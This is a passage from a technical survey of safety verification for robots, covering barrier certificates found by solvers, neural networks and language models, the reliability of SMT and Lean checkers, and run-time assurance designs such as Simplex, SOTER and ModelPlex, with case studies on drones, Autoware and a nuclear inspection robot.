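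Most duties need to hold only in part of the state space. In that case the decomposition may also use the inequality that defines the region. To prove that 2 − x is non-negative wherever 1 − x² is, one can write

2 − x = 1 + ½(x − 1)² + ½(1 − x²)

Every term on the right is non-negative in the region. The ½ in front of (1 − x²) is called a multiplier. In larger problems the multipliers are polynomials too, and the solver has to find them.

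If the solver has to find the barrier and the multipliers together, their unknown coefficients multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. The usual remedy is to alternate between two convex steps. The first fixes the barrier and solves for the multipliers and the controller, and the second fixes those and improves the barrier. This alternation can stall before it reaches the best barrier.

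The method also needs polynomial equations of motion, but the equations for a robot that turns contain sines and cosines. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle this. One divides the possible headings into sectors and, within each sector, replaces each curve with a straight line plus a bounded error. The error can reach 0.21 with four sectors and stays below 0.02 with 16, but with 16 sectors the barrier must satisfy 64 versions of the motion condition.

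The other way, polynomial lifting, replaces the heading θ with the pair c = cos θ and s = sin θ, as Mitsch and colleagues did in their proofs about ground robots. The equations for this pair are polynomial and exact, so one motion condition is enough. Lifting also removes the problem that a polynomial in θ can take different values at −180° and 180°, which are the same heading. Without a correction, the sector method's barrier had opposite signs for 39% of 10,000 pairs of descriptions of the same physical state.

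Chaubey and colleagues tested both approaches on a turning vehicle with five variables and a drone moving in a vertical plane with six. Each had to avoid one circular obstacle.

| Model | Method | Sampled states in the safe set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 16 sectors | 51.1% | 32.8 minutes |
| Vehicle | Lifting | 55.9% | 5.9 minutes |
| Drone | 16 sectors | 51.9% | 170.3 minutes |
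| Drone | Lifting | 56.0% | 114.4 minutes |

The shape of the set also matters, even though the differences in coverage look small. In 500 simulated journeys past the obstacle, the vehicle reached its goal every time with a safety filter using the lifted barrier, but only 92 times with the sector barrier. Neither filter allowed a collision. The gap was much narrower for the drone, with 386 arrivals against 366 in 443 journeys.

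A second search method builds several barriers in succession, each for a fixed command, and takes the union of their safe sets. Lifting helped with this method too. On the vehicle, seven lifted barriers covered over 99% of the sampled states, while the sector version needed 26 barriers to cover 97.7%.

A polynomial of degree four in five variables has 126 coefficients, and one in seven variables has 330. With 28 variables, enough for the position and speed of 14 arm joints, it has 35,960. This is far fewer than the number of points in a grid over the same variables, but the semidefinite programs contain many unknowns besides the barrier's coefficients.

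### Neural networks

A neural network can represent shapes that a low-degree polynomial cannot. The training procedure samples states, penalises the network wherever it violates a condition that the invariant must satisfy, and adds the checker's counterexamples to the training data. Good results on the samples do not show that the conditions hold at the states between them, and the checker must now analyse a long formula made of nested layers.

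FOSSIL 2.0, a widely used tool published in 2024, checks its trained networks with a logic solver. Another method, linear bound propagation, divides the state space into boxes and calculates, layer by layer, linear limits on the network's output in each box. If the limits show that a required condition holds throughout a box, the checker moves on. Otherwise, it can split the box and try again. The limits are conservative, so the method may fail to confirm a good barrier but does not approve a bad one. The amount of computation depends on the number of boxes, which can grow very quickly with the number of variables.

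Nikolaus Vertovec and colleagues applied this method to neural barrier functions in 2025. They checked that at every state some allowed command keeps the system safe, as a safety filter requires. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), Cao, Song and colleagues ran the method on eight systems. It certified four of them, and all four certificates passed a stricter recheck. Vertovec co-authored both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the four failures.

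### Language models that write formulas

A language model can propose a candidate without a template, much as an expert might try a formula that worked on a similar system. Taheri and colleagues built a program that looks up a similar solved problem and asks the model for a barrier and, if necessary, a controller. The program tests the answer on 5,000 sampled states and then sends it to a logic solver. If a condition fails, the model first adjusts the formula's coefficients and later changes its structure.

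They tested it on BarrierBench, a collection of 100 systems with one to eight variables. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 with a single prompt and 90 with the full program, while ChatGPT-4o solved 17 and 46 respectively. Claude found 49 of its 90 solutions on the first attempt, helped by the database of solved problems. The database helps more when a benchmark contains many similar systems, as this one does.

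The solvers could not always handle sines and cosines, so the program sometimes replaced them with Taylor approximations. A proof about the approximation applies to the original system only if one also bounds the error, as the sector method does.

Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, specifically for this task. They needed 100,000 solved examples and made them by working backwards. They picked a random polynomial B and then constructed a system for which B never increases:

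x′ = −∇B + S∇B

The first term moves the state in the direction that decreases B fastest. Because the matrix S is skew-symmetric, the second term moves the state along a contour, where B stays constant. If B = x² + y² − 1, for example, the state can spiral into the origin. Starting states are chosen near the lowest point of B, and unsafe states are chosen where B is high.

Once the trained model produces a candidate barrier, only the multipliers are unknown, so checking it is a convex problem and fast. Ren and Zhao compared the model with FOSSIL 2.0 and with PENBMI, a solver that works on the non-convex problem directly.

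| Variables | Trained language model | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |

FOSSIL 2.0 did best on systems with two and three variables, and the language model did best on those with four and five. The language model was also faster, averaging 1.8 seconds per system against 14.3 for FOSSIL 2.0. However, the 1,000 test systems came from the same backward procedure as the training data, which favours the trained model. Every test system has a polynomial barrier by construction, so the 39% that the model failed to solve all had solutions.

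### What a checker's answer is worth

The proposer can be unreliable as long as the checker is reliable. Three kinds of checker are common. Numerical solvers look for sum-of-squares decompositions using floating-point arithmetic. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers negate a proof obligation and look for values that satisfy the negation, and so violate the obligation. Lean, the proof language in which Qian and Platzer wrote their checker, accepts a proof obligation only when given a complete proof that its small core program can verify step by step.

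| Answer | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| No violation among the sampled states | Nothing about the states in between |
| A numerical solver finds a decomposition | The duty probably holds, but rounding errors need a separate check |
| An SMT solver answers "unsatisfiable" | No counterexample exists, so the duty holds |
| An SMT solver answers "satisfiable" | A counterexample exists, so the candidate fails |
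| An SMT solver answers "satisfiable within a tolerance" | Nothing either way |
| An SMT solver runs out of time | Nothing either way |
| Lean accepts a proof | The duty holds exactly as stated |
| Nobody finds a Lean proof | Nothing either way |

dReal, an SMT solver that can handle sines, cosines and exponentials, can return "satisfiable within a tolerance", which means that a slightly relaxed version of the question has a solution. For the trolley, the question might be whether h ever falls under full braking. With the correct formula d − v²/2, the rate of change of h is exactly zero. With d − 0.4999v², it is −0.0002 at 1 m/s, so that candidate is wrong. If the tolerance is 0.001, the relaxed question is whether the rate is ever below 0.001, and the answer is yes for both. dReal can therefore return the same answer for a valid barrier and an invalid one.

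Some earlier studies nevertheless accepted this answer, or left out a small region around a system's resting point that was difficult for the solvers. Cao and colleagues restored the exact conditions and rechecked 19 certificates that five existing tools had produced. Eleven passed, and four, all from a tool that relies on a numerical sum-of-squares solver, failed. For the other four, the solver could determine only that the question was satisfiable within its tolerance.

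### Four duties, one with a cosine

Cao and colleagues' program, LLM2Cert, combines a language model with SMT solvers and Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proposes up to five candidate invariants for each system, and a quick test on 5,000 sampled states removes the obviously wrong ones. The program then sends each proof obligation for a surviving candidate to the SMT solvers or to Lean. If the SMT solvers cannot settle an obligation, the program sends it to Lean. GPT-5.6 writes the Lean proofs but cannot change the statement it has to prove.

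The study's running example has two variables:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The controller may choose u₀ and u₁ between −1 and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). GPT-5.6 proposed the barrier W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is non-negative inside a circle of radius 1, and the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). This gives four duties:

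| Duty | Why it holds | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The commands stay between −1 and 1 | x/(1 + x²) is never larger than ½ in size | cvc5 (SMT) |
| W ≥ 0 at every starting state | x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.36 there, so W is at least 0.64 | Z3 (SMT) |
| W < 0 at every unsafe state | The unsafe disc comes no closer to the origin than 1.83 | Z3 (SMT) |
| W rises wherever W = 0 | See below | Lean |

The fourth duty contains a cosine, which Z3 and a third solver, Yices, do not support. dReal supports cosines but requires limits on the variables, and the problem covers the whole plane. An engineer could have supplied the limits without changing the question, since W = 0 already confines both variables to between −1 and 1. cvc5 ran out of time after 30 seconds. LLM2Cert passed the duty to Lean instead.

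On the circle W = 0, the rate of change of W is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + qx₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

where q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁². The proof bounds the terms as follows:

1. Neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1.
2. The product x₁x₂ is at most ½ in size and q is at most 1.4 in size, so the third term is at least −0.7.
3. A cosine is never below −1, so the last term is never negative.

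The rate is therefore at least 0.3, and W rises everywhere on the circle. GPT-5.6 had this argument essentially right from the start, but Lean accepted only its third attempt. The first failed because of the name it used for a known fact about cosines, and the second because of the way it applied that fact.

The last requirement is stricter than Nagumo's condition, which allows W to stay constant on the boundary. The trolley's stopping-distance rule would fail the stricter requirement, because full braking keeps h exactly at zero. A search under such strict conditions can therefore miss the largest safe set.

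### How much the two checkers add

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 systems. Some tasks concerned safety, and others concerned whether a system settles at a resting point. LLM2Cert verified 81 systems (77.1%), compared with 63 (60%) when it used the first proposal and no feedback. It verified 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean.

To compare the checkers fairly, the team then gave them the same 81 finished certificates. SMT solvers alone failed to prove 22 of them, even with 15 minutes for each proof obligation. All 22 involved systems with non-polynomial terms such as sines. For the 41 polynomial systems, the solvers proved all 41 certificates in under two seconds on average, while Lean proved 30 and took more than eight minutes for each. In the full runs, SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 obligations and Lean proved the other 43.

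The kind of feedback GPT-5.6 received strongly affected how many Lean proofs it repaired. Of 26 failed proofs, it repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when given sorted errors with suggestions of relevant known facts. Kabra and colleagues had seen a similar effect with KeYmaera X, where a summary of past failures helped more than a full record.

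Together, the five existing tools could attempt 51 of the systems. They certified 19 by their own standards, and LLM2Cert verified 40 under the strict standards. LLM2Cert missed two that the other tools had certified.

LLM2Cert ran out of time in most of its 24 failures. In six cases it produced no readable candidate within the 40 minutes allowed for each system, and in at least ten it was still working on a Lean proof. Such a failure does not show whether the system is safe.

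More variables make success less likely. LLM2Cert verified 66 of the 80 systems taken from the literature, but only eight of 14 newly constructed systems with five to ten variables. With either type of checker alone, it verified only one of the 14.

### Benchmarks and robots

These success rates depend heavily on the test systems. FOSSIL 2.0 solved 95% of Ren and Zhao's two-variable problems but certified only eight of the 49 systems Cao and colleagues tried it on. Chaubey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it failed to finish within 10,000 seconds on either the vehicle or the drone.

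Most published test systems are small and polynomial. Cao and colleagues collected 233 of them and kept 80 after removing duplicates, close variants and systems that were simpler than they looked. They kept only seven of the 29 systems with five or more variables. Nine of those 29 came from BarrierBench, and they removed all nine.

The team removed 54 of BarrierBench's 100 systems as too simple or redundant in structure. One of BarrierBench's published examples has four variables, but two of them decay to zero without affecting the others, so the real problem has only two. Taheri and colleagues' 90% success rate is therefore a poor guide to harder systems. However, LLM2Cert verified eight of the ten systems that their program had left unsolved.

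Many of BarrierBench's controlled systems are also easier to control than a robot, because the controller can act directly and without limit on every variable. In the running example, u₀ acts directly on x₁. If x₁ were a robot's position and x₂ its speed, the controller could change the position without first changing the speed, whereas real motors act only on the speed. Cao and colleagues added control limits to some of these systems, including the running example.

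Success can also be defined loosely. In the standard safety task, the proof covers a system only while it stays inside a chosen region, so it no longer applies if the region is bounded and the robot drives out of it. A safety invariant needs the stronger property that the system never leaves its safe set. LLM2Cert verified 45 of 54 standard safety tasks but only 7 of 13 tasks that required the stronger property.

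A verified set may also be too small to be useful, because LLM2Cert stops at the first valid certificate without enlarging the set. In the running example, the certified circle has a radius of 1, although the unsafe disc is 1.83 away. On a robot, a filter built from that barrier would block much harmless movement.

For a vehicle or drone with five or six variables and known equations, a program can now find a usable barrier in minutes or hours. The barrier is valid only for the obstacle used in the calculation, so a new layout may need a new search. A humanoid or walking robot has several times as many variables, plus ground contacts that none of these benchmarks include. Its designers still have to start from a simplified model or a backup manoeuvre.

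## Enforcing invariants while the robot runs

The main controller of a modern robot is often a neural network or a third-party program that nobody can prove safe. The robot can still keep its safety invariant if a simpler, trusted component takes over in time. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and both SMOF's monitor rules and barrier-based filters use it. The safety proof has to cover only the trusted component and the rule for using it, so it holds whatever faults the main controller has.

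### A fallback and a rule for using it

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using simplicity to control complexity*. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, describe its three parts:

- The advanced controller does the robot's work quickly and well, but comes without a safety guarantee.
- The safe controller is slower or more cautious, and engineers have proved that it keeps the robot in a safe set.
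- The decision module checks the robot's state at a fixed interval Δ and chooses which controller's commands reach the motors.

While the advanced controller is in charge, the decision module regularly checks which states the robot could reach before the safe controller could take effect. If any of them lies outside the safe set, the module switches to the safe controller. The calculation assumes the worst commands within the advanced controller's limits, so it doesn't depend on how that controller picks them. A team using a neural network as the advanced controller can therefore retrain it without repeating the proof.

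Suppose a neural network drives the trolley and may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The fallback is full braking at b = 1 m/s², and the safe set is d ≥ v²/(2b). The decision module checks the state every 0.1 s, and the fallback may need another 0.1 s to issue its first command. The table compares three switching rules for a trolley moving at 1 m/s.

| Switch to braking when | Distance at which the rule applies | Worst result |
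|---|---|---|
| The trolley reaches the wall | 0 m | It hits the wall at full speed |
| The trolley has left the safe set | Below 0.5 m | It hits the wall at 0.65 m/s, even if braking starts at once |
| Some command could take it out of the safe set within 0.2 s | Below 0.94 m | It stops just touching the wall |

The second rule fails because the trolley can be exactly 0.5 m from the wall at one check, accelerate until the next, and then need 0.61 m to stop with only 0.4 m left. The third rule looks two intervals ahead, one for the delay until the next check and one for the delay before the fallback's first command.

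The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, applies the same principle to a human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the recovery path is about to meet the ground. Acting that late matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would distrust a system that kept interrupting them.

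### Handing control back

According to Desai and colleagues, most earlier systems of this kind could switch only from the advanced controller to the safe one. After a single close call, such a robot works slowly for the rest of its mission. Their framework, SOTER, also lets the advanced controller resume, but only from states where no sequence of commands lasting 2Δ can take the robot out of the safe set.

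For the trolley at 1 m/s, the smaller set can begin as close as 0.94 m from the wall. With that choice, the trolley may switch between the network and braking many times. Braking keeps the spare distance constant while the required spare distance falls with the speed, so the network can regain control after a single interval of braking. It may then accelerate and trigger the brakes again. This is safe but makes the ride jerky. A designer can require more room before the network resumes, but the slower controller then runs for longer.

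A fallback can also leave the robot stranded. Suppose the trolley stops 1 cm from the wall. The network can safely have control for 0.2 s only if the trolley is at least 4 cm away, and the brakes cannot move it back. Someone has to pull it back, as with the runway robot that SMOF's rules stopped beside a prohibited zone. To rule this out, SOTER requires a fallback that always eventually returns the robot to the smaller set.

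### SOTER's conditions and its drones

A SOTER program consists of nodes, which are processes that run at fixed intervals and exchange messages on named channels called topics. To protect a component, the programmer declares its two controllers, the interval Δ and tests for the switching conditions. The compiler then generates the decision module and translates the program into C. The safety guarantee depends on these conditions:

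| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| Both controllers run at least once every Δ | The fallback acts soon after a switch |
| Both controllers send the same kinds of output | Either can replace the other |
| Under the fallback, the robot never leaves the safe set | The fallback preserves the invariant |
| From every safe state, the fallback eventually keeps the robot in the smaller set for at least Δ | The advanced controller can resume |
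| From the smaller set, no commands can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ | Handing back is safe |

Desai and colleagues proved an inductive invariant for any module that meets these conditions: either the fallback is in control and the state is safe, or the advanced controller is in control and no command can make the state unsafe within Δ. The proof does not depend on the fourth condition, which concerns only performance.

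The conditions about motion still have to be established for each robot, which the team did with reachability tools. The third condition is demanding. The team describes the drone's safe set as the space outside the obstacles, but the set has to limit speed as well as position, as the trolley's does.

The team protected three parts of a surveillance drone's software. One module replaced the route planner, in which the team had deliberately put bugs, whenever the planner produced a path through an obstacle. Another protected the controller that flies the drone between waypoints. The third monitored the battery. It landed the drone if the remaining charge, minus the most that any commands could use within 2Δ, was less than the charge needed to land from the greatest permitted height. The drone could resume its mission only with more than 85% charge.

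With the fast controller alone, the drone took 10 seconds to fly a test course but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with the SOTER module and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone.

In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 km, safe controllers took control 109 times to avert a possible failure. Advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone crashed 34 times. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time, which violated the first condition. This happened because the simulation relied on an ordinary operating system's timers. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but left that for future work.

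Modules can run side by side if they control different outputs. Their safety guarantees then all hold at once, but SOTER has no general method for coordinating their switches. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem when they moved the framework to ROS in *SOTER on ROS*. They wrote the robot software in P, a language for programs made of communicating state machines, and simulated two delivery robots. Three monitors, each with its own fallback, checked for collisions, leaving the permitted area and low battery.

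If several monitors raised an alarm at once, the robot prioritized the collision monitor, then the boundary monitor, then the battery monitor, an order the programmers set by hand. A robot waiting for another to pass could therefore delay recharging, and the order alone does not ensure that enough charge remains.

This version measures look-ahead in waypoints instead of seconds. A drone that looked two waypoints ahead stayed further from the walls than one that looked one ahead. But this version doesn't check the path between waypoints, so it gives a weaker guarantee than SOTER's original condition, which covers all reachable states.

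### Turning a proof into a monitor

A decision module needs a test that is correct and quick to evaluate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a test from a hybrid-system model that engineers have already proved safe. The resulting formula compares successive measurements, so it can also check during operation whether the machine fits the model.

For each variable x, the formula uses x for the old value and x⁺ for the new one. It is true if the model allows a step from the old values to the new ones. In differential dynamic logic, this is a diamond formula. The prover takes the program apart much as it does for a safety proof. A choice between two programs becomes "or", a test becomes a condition, and an assignment fixes a new value. For the trolley's controller, the result is

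d⁺ = d and v⁺ = v and t⁺ = 0 and (a⁺ = −b or (d > D and a⁺ = A))

The first two equations require that the controller itself changes neither the distance nor the speed, and the third requires that it restarts the clock. The part in brackets allows full braking at any time and acceleration only when there is enough room. If a neural network proposes a command that makes the formula false, the monitor brakes instead.

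A second formula covers the trolley's motion under a chosen acceleration a:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and v⁺ = v + at⁺ ≥ 0 and d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − at⁺²/2

Suppose the trolley is 3 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and brakes at 1 m/s² for 0.1 s. The formula predicts a speed of 0.9 m/s and a distance of 2.905 m. Worn brakes that deliver only 0.8 m/s² would leave the trolley at 0.92 m/s, so the monitor could detect the fault long before the trolley nears the wall. The model has to allow for measurement error, since an exact equation would fail at almost every step. A tolerance of 0.05 m/s would hide this fault in a single step, though the fault would show after longer braking.

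A monitor for the ground robot that Mitsch and colleagues modelled, with obstacles that move at up to V, needs these parts:

| Part | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Choice of action | The robot brakes fully, stays stopped, or takes a new curve with every obstacle beyond the required distance |
| Command limits | The commanded acceleration lies between −b and A |
| Timing | No more than ε seconds have passed since the last decision |
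| Robot's motion | Speed and position have changed as the command and curve predict |
| Obstacles' motion | No obstacle has moved further than V times the elapsed time |

If the robot's software makes a forbidden choice, the monitor can replace it with full braking, and the safety proof still applies. If an obstacle moves faster than the proof assumes, braking is still sensible, but the proof no longer guarantees safety. For example, the example robot at 1 m/s keeps about 1.70 m from obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s. If a person approaches at 2 m/s from that distance, the robot will still be moving at about 0.37 m/s when they collide, even if it brakes immediately.

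The monitor is itself a program and could contain mistakes. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by generating monitors and carrying the proof down to their executable code. The team used three provers and checked the reasoning of one, KeYmaera X, in another, Isabelle/HOL. The proof still assumes that the physical world behaves as modelled, which the monitors check at run time. The team tried the monitors on ordinary commercial robot hardware.

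### A neural network on the motorway

A ModelPlex formula can also test a neural network before anyone uses it. Prebet and colleagues used one formula in three ways for a car in a single highway lane. Their model assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as possible and that the controlled car's brakes may deliver only their guaranteed minimum.

The simplest use is a monitor that brakes whenever the network's action violates the formula. A shield is less restrictive, because the network scores three actions (brake, hold speed, accelerate) and the shield selects the highest-scoring one that satisfies the formula. The third use is verification. The program NCubeV searches for states that satisfy the model's invariant but in which the network's action violates the formula. If it finds none, the network can drive without a monitor, provided the real system behaves as the model describes.

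NCubeV found 14,917 regions of such states for the first network in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. The simulated drivers had seldom braked hard during the network's training.

The team then ran 1,000 simulations with a hard-braking car ahead, all starting from states in which a crash was avoidable. The unprotected network crashed in 99.6% of them, and adding either the monitor or the shield prevented every crash. The monitor was a Python program and lacked the guarantees of verified compilation. The monitor and the shield each also tripled the network's average reward, a score that includes driving performance, because crashes end a run early.

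For the second network, the team made hard braking common in training. The network never crashed in 1,000 test runs, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions where the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations from these regions led to 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead. By the rule of three, the test runs bound the crash rate at about 0.3%, but only for starting states drawn in the same way, whereas NCubeV searched specifically for unsafe states.

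The simulator caused some of the problems. In its default configuration, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up towards 15 m/s when the network chose to brake. The team had to train new networks with direct control over acceleration. Even then, the second network's car crashed in 221 simulations in which it braked fully, although the proof rules this out. The simulator's time steps were too long, and these crashes disappeared when the steps were shortened.

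The shield should normally apply only while a check confirms that the surroundings behave as modelled. The simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states, so the team replaced it with a weaker check that the current state satisfies the invariant. Because the proof only partly covers the simulator's behaviour, the zero crash rate is a measured result for this simulator rather than a proven one.

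### Comparing Autoware with its model

For a large existing program, a first step is to record how often it stays within a verified model. Ishii (2026) did this in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* for the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that steers and accelerates a vehicle along a planned path. The safety property concerns how accurately the vehicle follows that path and does not cover obstacles.

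The path consists of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed. Ishii adapted an earlier ground-robot model that describes the next waypoint from the vehicle's point of view. If x is the distance ahead to the waypoint, y its distance to the left and k the curvature of the vehicle's path, the motion is

x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a

These equations contain no sines or cosines. The controller may choose any k and a, provided that the waypoint lies within a tolerance ε of the arc the vehicle is following and the vehicle either has a suitable speed already or has enough distance left to reach one.

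Ishii proved that a vehicle obeying these constraints stays within the tolerance around its arc and reaches the waypoint at a speed within the permitted range. Ishii also proved that the vehicle can reach the waypoint whenever it is moving and the waypoint lies ahead. Like the earlier liveness proofs, this one shows that some sequence of commands succeeds, not that Autoware will choose it.

The experiment used 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each run in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has a more detailed vehicle model. A script cut the recordings into overlapping stretches, each ending when the vehicle reached or passed its initial target. It then checked the model's constraints at every step. The table shows the results for tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

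| Stretches of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Did not satisfy the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Satisfied all constraints and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Satisfied all constraints but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Violated a constraint but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Violated a constraint and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

At every tolerance tested, no stretch that satisfied the constraints missed its target. This is useful evidence about Autoware, since the liveness theorem alone would have allowed misses. But the stretches overlap and share routes, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials. The model also left roughly a sixth of the driving uncovered in one simulator and more than a fifth in the other.

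Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path with an accuracy of about 0.2–0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. At a tolerance of 0.05 m, the share of tasks that satisfied the constraints and reached the target fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. These results exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings because planning or control failed.

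The monitor examined recordings after each run and did not intervene. Ishii considers it fast enough to run during driving but leaves enforcement to future work. Enforcement would also require a safe fallback action for when the vehicle strays from its model.

### A supervisor for nuclear inspection

Safe-ROS, the architecture for the nuclear inspection robot described earlier, runs a small verified supervisor alongside ordinary ROS navigation software. The navigation software uses the dynamic window algorithm. Mitsch and colleagues proved the algorithm's principle safe, but nobody has verified this implementation or the position estimates it depends on. The supervisor reads the laser sensor and requests a stop if anything is within 5 cm. A third program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the motors and replaces speed commands with zero when it receives a stop request.

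Benjumea and colleagues wrote the supervisor in Gwendolen, a language for programs that act on explicit beliefs, and verified the two safety components with different tools:

| Component | Tool | What the team proved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | AJPF, a model checker for such programs | If it believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped |
| Interceptor | Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier | After a stop request it outputs zero speed, and otherwise it passes commands on unchanged |

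The first result is weaker than it looks because the supervisor's belief that the robot has stopped does not come from measuring the wheels. The supervisor's only plan is to send the stop request and then add this belief, and the model checker confirms that this plan runs. The second proof covers a Dafny version of the interceptor's logic, but the robot runs a separate Python program.

In simulation, the robot visited three inspection points in a nuclear waste store and returned to its starting point. The supervisor stopped it so often that the team changed the navigation settings to keep its paths further from obstacles, but the supervisor still intervened at times.

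Benjumea and colleagues are open about what is missing:

- The proofs do not cover sensor errors, delayed messages or faulty motors, and the team did not verify the operating system.
- The supervisor and the navigation software share a computer and a laser sensor, so one fault could disable both. The final design is supposed to separate them.
- No proof shows that the two systems together keep the robot safe.
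- Tests with deliberately injected faults are still to come, and nuclear regulators or site operators would have to accept the verification tools.

They also acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the supervisor's present job. A programmable supervisor would be more useful for responses such as leading the robot back to a door, which they plan to study next.

### What it costs to check messages

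General tools can place monitors between a robot's programs without a purpose-built interceptor. ROSRV intercepts ROS messages and generates monitors from formal specifications. It requires no changes to ROS or to the robot's own programs. Huang, Erdogan and colleagues tested it on a commercial robot (*ROSRV*, 2014).

ROSMonitoring, a later tool, can publish a warning when a message violates a property, or it can enforce the property directly by intercepting messages between sender and receiver and withholding those that violate it. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extended the tool to service calls, in which one program sends another a request and waits for the reply.

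The new version can also handle messages that arrive in the wrong order. In the test system for a firefighting drone, a battery reports its charge and a second program turns the charge into a status such as "warning". If the status reaches the monitor before the charge it is based on, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. To prevent this, the new version can hold messages back until it has at least one from every channel, then release the earliest.

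In ten runs without this ordering, monitoring added a negligible delay to service calls but often gave wrong verdicts. With ordering, every verdict was correct, but the delays were substantial. At one point the monitor held battery messages until the 60th arrived, because another channel was silent. The battery sent 25 messages a second, so the first had waited more than two seconds. Ordering can also block a robot if the monitor is waiting for a message from a program that can't send it until it receives one the monitor is holding.

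Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues recommend ordering for safety-critical systems in which speed is not the top priority. Ordering would not suit a monitor that has to stop a moving robot. In two seconds, a trolley at 1 m/s travels 2 m, four times its stopping distance.

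## When the model does not match the robot

A safety proof protects a robot only while the robot and its surroundings behave as the model describes. The table lists five kinds of mismatch that can make the robot unsafe even though the theorem is still true. The wet floor is an invented example, and the dog comes from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024). The other three are faults that Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues report in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021).

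| Mismatch | What the model assumes | What happens on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physical bounds | The brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s² | On a wet floor they manage only 0.5 m/s² |
| Missed or misplaced objects | The robot knows where every obstacle is | A dog crosses the road, but the car's vision software has no category for dogs |
| Delays and sampling | Messages arrive at a steady rate | A warehouse robot's software sends them too rarely |
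| Software that departs from the model | The robot keeps to its speed limit | A drone keeps to the limit in each direction but exceeds it overall |
| Hazards nobody listed | The robot can collide only with outside objects | A robot arm strikes its own body |

A wrongly chosen safe state, such as pulling over when a person is under the car, also belongs in the last row.

### Braking on a wet floor

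A robot drives at 1 m/s, and its safety proof assumes that it can brake at 1 m/s². It should then stop within 0.5 m, so if it brakes 0.6 m from an obstacle, it seems to have 10 cm to spare. On a wet floor the tyres grip less and the robot slows by only 0.5 m/s². It now needs 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 m to stop, and it strikes the obstacle at

√(1² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63 m/s

The spare 10 cm would have been enough only if the brakes had delivered at least 0.83 m/s².

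A monitor such as ModelPlex could soon detect that the robot is slowing at half the expected rate, but by then the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the designers have to set the right deceleration bound beforehand. If they had assumed 0.5 m/s², the robot could have been moving at no more than 0.77 m/s when it was 0.6 m from the obstacle. However, it would also keep twice the braking distance on dry floors.

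Other mismatches can have the same effect. Suppose the floor is dry and the robot brakes when its map shows the obstacle 0.5 m away. If the obstacle is really 0.3 m away, the robot again hits it at 0.63 m/s. The same happens if the map is right but the brakes respond 0.2 s late. The proved distances for ground robots can include terms for such errors, but someone still has to know how large the errors can get.

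### Faults in finished robot software

Zizyte and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years. Their paper covers nine of them, five proprietary and four open-source. They recorded the messages that a robot's programs exchanged during a demonstration or an ordinary test, then replayed them with changed values and watched how the software responded.

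This kind of testing usually looks for software crashes. The team also checked safety invariants, such as speed limits, and counted the bugs that looking only for crashes would have missed.

| System | Bugs found | Bugs that only an invariant check revealed |
|---|---|---|
| A, unmanned ground vehicle | 27 | 22 |
| B, search-and-rescue robot | 2 | 1 |
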